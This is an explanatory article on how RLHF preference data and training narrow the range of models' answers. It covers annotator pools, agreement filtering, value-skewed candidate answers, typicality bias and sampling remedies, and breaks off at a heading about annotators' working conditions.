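# Loss of diversity in RLHF preference data, and its effects on how models behave

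## What are preference data, and where can their variety be lost?

Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge preferred, or how the judge scored them. The judge may be a person, called an annotator, or an AI model. Developers of chat models use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that comes after a model has learned language in general from a very large body of text. RLHF makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that the judges liked.

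People disagree about what makes a good answer, and most requests have more than one good answer. Preference data can preserve this variety or lose it, and training can then reduce whatever variety remains. At worst, the trained model gives nearly everyone the same advice in the same tone.

Some of the loss of variety is deliberate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. But a false belief and a minority taste can look alike in the data, because both appear as answers that some annotators picked and others did not.

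### One comparison from start to finish

Companies now publish little about how they collect these judgements, so the best worked example is an old one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

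OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers that annotators had written for about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model then produced four to nine answers to each new prompt, and an annotator ranked them.

About 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and kept those who did well on a test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they identified harmful text. They had detailed written guidelines and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Some of their apparent preferences reflected OpenAI's policy rather than their own taste. The company prioritized helpfulness to the user when it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

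A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons, but these are not independent opinions. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the pairs from each ranking were so correlated that the reward model overfitted after a single pass, and the team had to process each ranking as a unit. The number of comparisons in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to its variety.

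That next model is the reward model, which developers train on the comparisons to predict, as a single number, how highly an annotator would judge any given answer. In the last step, the SFT model answers further prompts (about 31,000 in this case), the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage, the reward model's scores replace the 40 contractors' judgments. Developers can then repeat the process with new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

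Any two contractors gave the same verdict 72.6% of the time, which the team considered quite high for such a complex task, but they still differed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

Other companies collect judgements differently. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes five-point scales that allow ties and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that does not. Developers commonly reduce each judgement to "A beat B" before they train the reward model, so a strong preference and a hesitant one count the same. The judgement also only compares the answers shown, which may all be wrong or all be right.

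### From choices to probabilities

To turn choices into rewards, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap, so equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, the gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. A split of 51 to 49 corresponds to a gap of 0.04, and 90 to 10 to a gap of 2.2.

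Only the gap of 0.41 remains from the 60 to 40 split. The same gap could come from a hundred annotators who each pick A six times out of ten, or from sixty who always pick A and forty who always pick B. A developer might want to treat these two cases very differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, reports that when annotators differ in kind and the data contain only pairwise choices, no finite amount of data can identify the underlying mixture of preferences, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. OpenAI's contractors produced such rankings in 2022, but the training formula split them into pairs. Real choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale of rewards can represent.

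If a developer simply maximised the reward, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Training therefore charges a cost, the KL penalty, for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training (normally the SFT model). The goal becomes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. This goal has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write as follows:

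π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is one possible answer, and r(x, y) is that answer's reward. The trained model gives the answer with probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r(x, y)/β).

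Suppose that β is 1 and that A and B, with their reward gap of 0.41, are the only two possible answers. If the reference model gives them equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' votes. If the reference model gives A 80% of the time, the trained model gives it about 86% of the time. The trained model can therefore differ from the annotators' votes even when the reward model reproduces them perfectly, because its answers also depend on the reference model and β. These percentages describe the ideal solution, which actual training only approaches.

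Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula above to express the reward through the two models' probabilities, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, and put that into the Bradley–Terry formula. The Z terms cancel, and this quantity remains for training to minimise on each comparison:

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

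Here σ is the logistic function. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight when the model currently has the two in the wrong order. DPO has the same ideal solution, so switching to it does not by itself change how β and the reference model affect variety.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates preference training with the prompt "Please suggest a drink" and two possible answers, coffee and tea. The same example can also distinguish four terms that writers on this subject often conflate.

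| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing of preference data | A fall in the range of people, prompts, answers or judgements that the data contain | Both candidate answers suggest coffee, so nobody has the chance to choose tea |
| Preference collapse | The near-disappearance of minority preferences from a trained model although the data record them | 51% of annotators choose coffee and 49% tea, and the trained model suggests coffee almost every time |
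| Mode collapse | A model's habit of giving one or a few answers where many would be acceptable | Asked in a hundred separate conversations, the model suggests coffee in all of them, whatever its training data held |
| Model collapse | The loss of rare content when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models | One answer in a hundred suggests kvass; a sample of 100 answers for training the next model has a 37% chance of containing no kvass at all |

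The term preference collapse comes from Xiao and colleagues. They point out that if training maximises the reward with no penalty, the ideal solution when preferences split 51 to 49 is to give the majority's answer every time.

These conditions can occur separately. If a model learns only from coffee drinkers and suggests only coffee, it shows mode collapse and its data were narrow. But it reflects those data accurately, and training erased no minority preference because the data contained none. Someone who sees only a model's answers can detect mode collapse, but will usually need the preference data to tell which of the other conditions lies behind it.

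Papers disagree about how the KL penalty affects mode collapse. Rafailov and colleagues write that it keeps answers diverse and stops the model from settling on single high-reward answers. Raheja and Pochhi list mode collapse among the effects of an overly strong penalty, although they also say the penalty maintains diversity. The formula supports Rafailov and colleagues. As the penalty's strength, β, grows, the ideal solution approaches the reference model, so a very strong penalty leaves the model about as varied as before. A strong penalty would look like a cause of mode collapse only if the reference model was already narrow.

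### Where variety drops out

Along the path of a single comparison there are four points at which variety can go missing.

Variety can first be lost in the choice of who judges and what they see. Ouyang and colleagues partly tested the effect of who judges by training reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of their contractors and testing them on those of the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so the models had not just learned the quirks of individuals. But all the contractors had passed the same screening and followed the same guidelines, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else. OpenAI limited prompts to 200 per user and filtered out near-duplicates, though more than 96% of the data were in English. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons of answers from the model family they are training, because such data work better. Those answers are likely to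 resemble one another.

Variety may also be lost when annotators are tired, hurried or upset, because they may then choose differently than they otherwise would, and perhaps more like other annotators. This second point is the least settled of the four, since few studies have tested it directly on preference data.

Training is the third place where variety can be lost. The formulas above show that a trained model's split between two answers need not match the annotators' split, and small values of β can greatly widen the difference. Unlike the effects of strain, this follows mathematically from the assumptions.

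Finally, variety can be lost when developers reuse models trained on earlier comparisons. They collect new comparisons of such a model's answers, and some also use such a model as a judge. If one round of training removes a kind of answer, annotators in the next round cannot choose it.

### Human preference data in 2026

Preference data are no longer the only source of reward at this stage of training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses two newer sources alongside RLHF, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks suit mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run it against tests. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time, after which the scores are combined into a single reward. *RubricHub* (2026) presents rubrics as the way to extend this kind of training to open-ended requests, which have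 no correct answer to check against.

Open-ended requests are also where people's tastes differ most, so it matters where the rubrics and AI judges come from. Some come from preference data. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a system where one model writes rubrics, another uses them to score answers, and both are rewarded in training for matching recorded pairwise preferences. If those preferences are narrow, the rubrics could be too. Other projects give people only a small role. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, overall scores and code-based checks, and uses three ordinary users, alongside several AI judges, only to sanity-check the results.

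The large companies still use human judgements. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google sells preference tuning for its Gemini models as a service, in which customers supply prompts, each with one preferred and one dispreferred answer.

It is unclear how much of the training relies on such data. Since August 2026 the European Union has been enforcing a rule that providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" and mentions feedback buttons for users, but gives no amounts and no information about the annotators. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) mentions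 "human-preference data" for the Gemini 3 Pro family without further detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention preference data, but OpenAI may still use them, since the official form has no line for them and OpenAI does mention data that it and its vendors create. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of these summaries and found that vague and incomplete information was a recurring problem.

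Companies voluntarily disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models, and training data were among the most opaque topics. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the questions and the set of companies had both changed. In 2024, some companies told the index's researchers that they used no human labour to create training data, so some models may not have been trained on human preferences.

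Hardly any preference data are public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them, though Lambert's *Lecture 8* says "very few". The largest recent releases are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. Little is published partly because data vendors' default terms often forbid it. Human data are also expensive. Lambert puts a small contract at around $500,000, with much of the early material wasted, and many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. The balance between human and AI judgements in the leading models is unknown outside the companies that make them. Researchers who want to measure a loss of variety in human preference data therefore have to use the few public datasets or pay for their own.

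## How can careful annotation still give narrow data?

Annotators who are rested, attentive and well paid can still produce narrow preference data, because the range of judgements also depends on who the annotators are, what instructions they follow, which answers they see and which tastes they share. Quality checks rarely detect these causes because nobody has made a mistake, and some checks narrow the data further.

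### Who judges

Very few people judged the answers in early RLHF. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Anthropic's early public HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of them made most of the comparisons. If those 28 people all prefer cheerful answers, collecting more comparisons from them will measure that preference more precisely without showing what other people prefer.

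Recent datasets have much larger pools of annotators. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024, with 1,500 annotators who talked to 21 models, mostly about subjects connected with their values. PRISM keeps each person's choices separate, so researchers can see who preferred what. Nvidia's latest dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The vendors Scale AI and Translated recruited and managed them. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built at Meta, has 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

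| | HH | PRISM | HelpSteer3-Preference | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 40,476 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | Over 6,400 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 20% | 66% |
| People judging each prompt | 1 | 1 | 3 to 5, merged into one score | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts |

A large pool of annotators may not be representative. Only 473 of PRISM's annotators belong to its balanced samples of the US and UK populations. HelpSteer3's vendors recruited for expertise, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. It makes sense to have experts judge whether a program runs, but it is less clear that they are the right people to judge how a beginner would like the program explained.

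Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked their vendor for annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, education and ethnicity, but did not get them. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software, and some needed help over live video calls. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor audited written explanations in English. In the US sample, 77% had finished post-secondary education and only 8% had stopped at secondary school or earlier. The team ran a second round of recruitment and chose a subset of 2,215 people with a reasonable balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education.

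### How guidelines and agreement checks remove dissent

Guidelines can override annotators' own tastes, as OpenAI's sometimes did for InstructGPT. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators judging code had to check that it had enough comments and followed established coding styles, so even a programmer who liked terse, uncommented code had to mark it down. A company that wants a consistent product has good reason to set such rules, but hiring more annotators will not add variety on the points they settle. Community Alignment instead instructed annotators to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value.

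After annotation, Wang and colleagues filtered the HelpSteer3 scores for agreement. Three to five people had independently scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most and discarded the rest. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They released pairs that came out at zero, but left them out of reward-model training.

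| Scores given | Scores kept | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +1, −2, −3 | +2, +2, +1 | The second answer is better (+2) |
| +2, +2, −2, −2 | None, because any three differ by four points | Nothing |
| +1, +1, −1 | All three, with an average of 0.33 | Nothing, because the average rounds to zero |

In the top row, two of five people held the opposite view, one of them strongly, but the final score doesn't reflect their disagreement. Opinion really was divided in the other two rows, and those cases never reach the reward model.

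Wang and colleagues explain that a large disagreement suggests either that annotators missed something important or that the task was "overly subjective". The filter therefore removes judgements that missed a bug in a program, but also differences in taste, which are worth keeping if the aim is to learn the range of people's tastes. Filtering also inflates the agreement figures that dataset builders use to show quality. HelpSteer3 reports a weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.89 out of 1. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the removal of outliers and disputed pairs, so the figure is weak evidence of how far the original annotators agreed.

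The vendor managing the annotation may also affect the scores. Scores cluster around −2 and +2 in the parts of HelpSteer3 that Scale AI managed, but around zero in the multilingual part, which Translated managed. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. Scale AI may train its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality.

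The format of the question can also hide preferences. An earlier Nvidia paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), examined pairs of answers with the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale. When annotators compared the two answers directly, they consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A dataset of separate ratings would have recorded all of these pairs as ties.

### What annotators see

Annotators can only choose among the answers in front of them. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a religious annotator can only pick the least bad one, and the dataset will record it as the preferred reply.

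Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how often this might happen, using a survey of 15,000 people and tests of 21 models. They started from two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy).

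The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a blog headline. Of these, 70% concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism. For each prompt, the team had Llama-3.3-70B write several answers and picked three by hand, one near each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth answer was Llama's default. The polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries, and each person chose their favourite answer to 20 of the prompts. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on each dimension.

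Each of the 21 models then answered the same prompts 20 times. A judge built on GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one, and the team scored the models the same way it had scored the people.

People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but the models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. The team took the lowest score of any model on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, while in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

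People differed much more within each of the five countries than between them. For everyday requests like these, hiring annotators in more countries may therefore add less variety than one would expect.

The 41% figure is less reliable than it looks because it leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which was the most common choice in some places. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The team excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four answers. Including them moves people's scores towards self-expression, although many people in each country remain on the survival side.

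The survey's measurements of individual people are also noisy. About 14 of the 20 prompts that each person saw concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven for each if they were evenly split. Excluding the 61% of choices that went to the default, a typical American's position on a dimension is based on about three choices. With so few, people with identical values would look quite scattered, and so would people who were choosing by tone. A model's score, however, is averaged over all the prompts. The survey therefore probably exaggerates how much people's values differ, but it does show that people often pick kinds of answer that models seldom write.

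Another of the team's measurements, which does not depend on the survey choices, shows more clearly how rarely the models express certain values. Annotators for preference datasets usually see at most four answers to a prompt. When each of the 21 models gave four independent answers to a prompt about traditional values, at least one answer was traditional in only 15% of cases, on average. For survival values, the figure was 30%.

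### Why a higher temperature does not help

The usual way to get different answers from one model is to sample at a higher temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance at each step. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had already set the temperature to one, which is high for everyday use. They compared this with lower settings, including zero, and found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values in the answers.

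Temperature acts on one word at a time, but an answer's stance depends on many words fitting together. At temperature one, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times. The wording varied, but every reply had the same attitude, beginning with "Of course!" and asking what was on the user's mind. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that models kept giving similar answers at high temperatures. They trace part of the problem to chat templates, the fixed markers that divide a conversation into turns. Raising the temperature further also has drawbacks. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that higher temperatures are only weakly linked to novelty and more strongly linked to incoherence.

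Zhang, Milli and colleagues got much more variety by having the model write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. This is possible because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. When GPT-4o was prompted this way about procrastination, one answer was to try just five minutes of the task, and another was that life is not all about productivity. The share of sets covering traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share covering survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

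If every prompt were alike, a 15% chance of at least one traditional answer among four independent answers would mean that each answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers to raise the chance of at least one traditional answer to 60%, more than an annotator would want to read.

### What a reward model can learn from similar answers

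The Bradley–Terry formula shows why similar answers are such a problem. Suppose that an annotator's reward for an answer is w·v + q, where v is how traditional the answer is, w is how much the annotator cares about that, and q covers everything else. The choice between A and B depends on the gap

r_A − r_B = w(v_A − v_B) + (q_A − q_B)

If the two answers are equally traditional, v_A − v_B is zero and w has no effect on the choice. A devout annotator and a militant atheist who agree on everything else will then make the same choices, and collecting more comparisons of this kind will not reveal the difference between them.

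Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this by training models. They paired the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations (5,463 for training and 608 for testing) with three sets of answers. The first set was sampled independently from a single Llama model, the second was PRISM's own answers from 21 models, and the third had a single Llama model write four deliberately different answers together. The GPT-4o judge then acted as an annotator with a single fixed value, always choosing, for example, the most traditional answer. After training two Llama models on these choices, the team measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, with 50% meaning no improvement.

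These are the win rates for the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

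The annotator here applied the same criterion throughout, yet with ordinary candidate answers the model learned almost nothing about traditional values. Generating the answers with 21 models instead of one helped only a little, which is a problem for datasets that rely on a mixture of models for variety, such as HelpSteer3, which uses 17. Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, deliberately different answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations.

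Some of those combinations are not fair comparisons. One of the methods, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, made some models refuse nearly everything, so the team raised the KL penalty until this stopped. For survival values, the final penalty was 0.4 with ordinary answers and 0.1 or less with deliberately different ones. The weaker penalty may account for part of their advantage. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they all come from runs with β at 0.05.

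The judge, GPT-4o, also makes errors. It agreed with human labels on 80% to 91% of the survey answers, depending on the language and dimension, and on 86% and 78% of a sample of PRISM comparisons. These errors do little to weaken the negative finding, because the same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, and the models still failed to learn traditional values as the judge labeled them. But a win rate of 81% shows only that GPT-4o usually picked the trained model's answers, and nobody checked whether people with traditional values liked them better.

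Another limit is that the study covers only two value dimensions. These are among the best-known differences between people, so if ordinary datasets fail on them, they probably fail on subtler ones too. The success of the remedy is harder to generalise, as the team accepts. The instruction asked for diverse values and the tests measured values, so the remedy might do nothing for differences in humour, length or level of detail.

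The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons collected between April and October 2025. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately different answers and one default answer, and in later turns among four different ones. They explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can study both how people divide over one prompt and how consistently one person chooses. This can help show whether a 60 to 40 split comes from undecided people or from two settled camps. However, all the answers come from Llama-3.3-70B, so the dataset still lacks any perspective that this model does not produce even when asked for diversity.

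Reward models and AI judges already in use show a similar lean. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave six of them pairs of synthetic answers that differed in values and style. Without any information about the user, the models tended to prefer secular values and wordy, confident text. Using the same two value dimensions, the researchers classed 41% of about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents as both traditional and survival-oriented, and 29% as both secular and self-expressive. The experiment does not show where the lean comes from. The annotators, the candidate answers and the models' initial training text could all contribute.

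### A shared taste for familiar text

People shown varied answers may still make similar choices. The Americans in the YouGov survey chose the default answer over three hand-picked alternatives 61% of the time, when random choice would give 25%. The default answers may have been better written, but people may also like text that sounds ordinary.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this taste appears throughout preference data, and they call it typicality bias. They draw on well-known findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. An annotator choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore unknowingly favour the one that sounds more like other jokes.

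To test this, the researchers measured how typical a piece of text is by the probability that a base model, one with no preference training, gives it. Such a model has learned from an enormous amount of writing, so it gives conventional phrasing a high probability. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, the first of Nvidia's datasets, choosing pairs whose answers human annotators had scored equally for correctness. They then checked whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher score for helpfulness.

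Each additional standard deviation of typicality multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.42 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and by 1.47 with GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above raised the chance of winning from about 41% to about 59%. The strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 and 0.65 respectively. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, α was slightly lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

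They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because they could not match those answers for correctness. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the annotator was GPT-4, not a person.

Even the main test may overstate the bias, because equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign it a higher probability. Some of what the researchers count as a preference for typical text could then be a preference for good writing. As *Is the Judge Its Twin?* points out, text deliberately sampled to be improbable is often defective. An experiment that varied familiarity while holding every other quality fixed would settle the matter, but the HelpSteer ratings cannot.

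### How a mild bias sharpens the model's answers

The consequences follow from the formula for the ideal trained model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus a bonus for typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

They also include a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, which cancels out. The ideal trained model is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Putting in the reward gives

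π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β) · exp((α/β) log π_ref(y|x))

The last factor is just π_ref(y|x) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref at the front leaves

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the r_true factor is the same for all of them, so the trained model's probabilities are the reference model's raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to 1. An exponent above 1 shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones.

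Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the reference model produces one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The odds between the jokes rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, so the trained model produces the more common joke about 92% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β = 1, the exponent is 1.5 and that joke's share is about 65%. If α were zero, its share would stay at 60%.

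Nobody in this example thinks the favourite is the better joke, and the reward model makes no errors. The process therefore differs from amplifying a real majority preference, although a small β makes both worse. More annotation would not help. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, and that such effects persist however much preference data there is.

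The measured α of 0.57 can't go straight into the exponent, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(Lβ). With β at 0.1, that is 6.7 for a one-token answer and 1.03 for a 200-token answer.

The bias still affects long answers, because the probabilities of whole answers differ so much that even a small exponent matters. The odds ratio gives a better sense of the size. If annotators' odds favour the more typical of two answers by 1.42, the ideal trained model multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.42 to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 this is 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. This figure is predicted from the formula, not measured, and it assumes that all of the 1.42 is bias. It also uses typicality under the base model, while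 the penalty normally refers to the model after supervised fine-tuning. If those two models differ much, a single exponent no longer describes the effect, although the pull towards typical text remains.

### Asking the model for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%, and a lower threshold gives more variety.

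The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. If asked for a joke, it gives the most typical joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a typical distribution, which may be close to the one in the text it first learned from. Their formal argument exaggerates by assuming that the collapse is total, but they also tested the idea on a simple case. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged ten attempts. The result closely matched how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, whereas direct requests for a state kept producing California and Texas.

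In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised a computed measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct prompting. One test used a prompt for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three stories written under direct prompting all opened with a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about a friend's email, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

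Thirty people per task also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct request | Request for a list | Request for a list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities helped more with poems and stories. The method takes more compute because the model has to write several answers, and weaker models sometimes wrote worse ones. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

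Later work has questioned whether the probabilities are needed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question, and left verbalized sampling out of the main experiments because it did about as well or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct answers and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, verbalized sampling was slightly ahead, at 93.8% against 92.4%. These were simple factual questions, so the result does not contradict the gains for poems and stories. But it suggests that much of the benefit comes from having the model write several answers together, which negatively correlated sampling also does.

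It is also unclear what the probabilities mean outside simple cases, since nobody knows the correct probability of, for example, a joke. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked the probabilities only for closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages.

Other results support the more basic claim that a trained model can still describe variety that it does not show when it answers one request at a time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested a Llama model on choices of flight destination. Repeated single requests gave degenerate distributions at both low and high temperature, while one request for a whole distribution gave a rich one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same gap and links it to instruction tuning. It also notes that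 some applications have to make many separate calls to a model, and a single description cannot replace those calls.

Verbalized sampling does not change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring some of a model's layers to their state before later training increased diversity even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling. The narrowness that verbalized sampling treats is also not universal. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small chat models with human answers to social surveys and programming problems. On the surveys, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On the programming problems, some of the models' solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call typicality bias a "pervasive" cause of mode collapse. They may be right about the bias, but the claim is too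 strong if it means that every model collapses on every task.

The method may be most useful to people who build preference datasets as a way to produce candidate answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, lists it for that purpose. The annotators who then choose among the answers will still have the same tastes as before. Using an AI judge instead would not obviously help, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper's own experiments suggest that this preference does not come mainly from preference training and the other late stages, which made the models' writing more predictable but hardly changed what they preferred as judges.

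## What do rushed, tired or distressed annotators do to the data?

Many annotators work tired, though even rested ones can produce narrow preference data. Annotators describe short time limits, low pay, close supervision and upsetting material, and reporters and unions have documented these conditions fairly well. Researchers know much less about how the conditions change annotators' choices, or whether strain narrows the data by pushing many people towards the same kind of answer.

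### What the workers report

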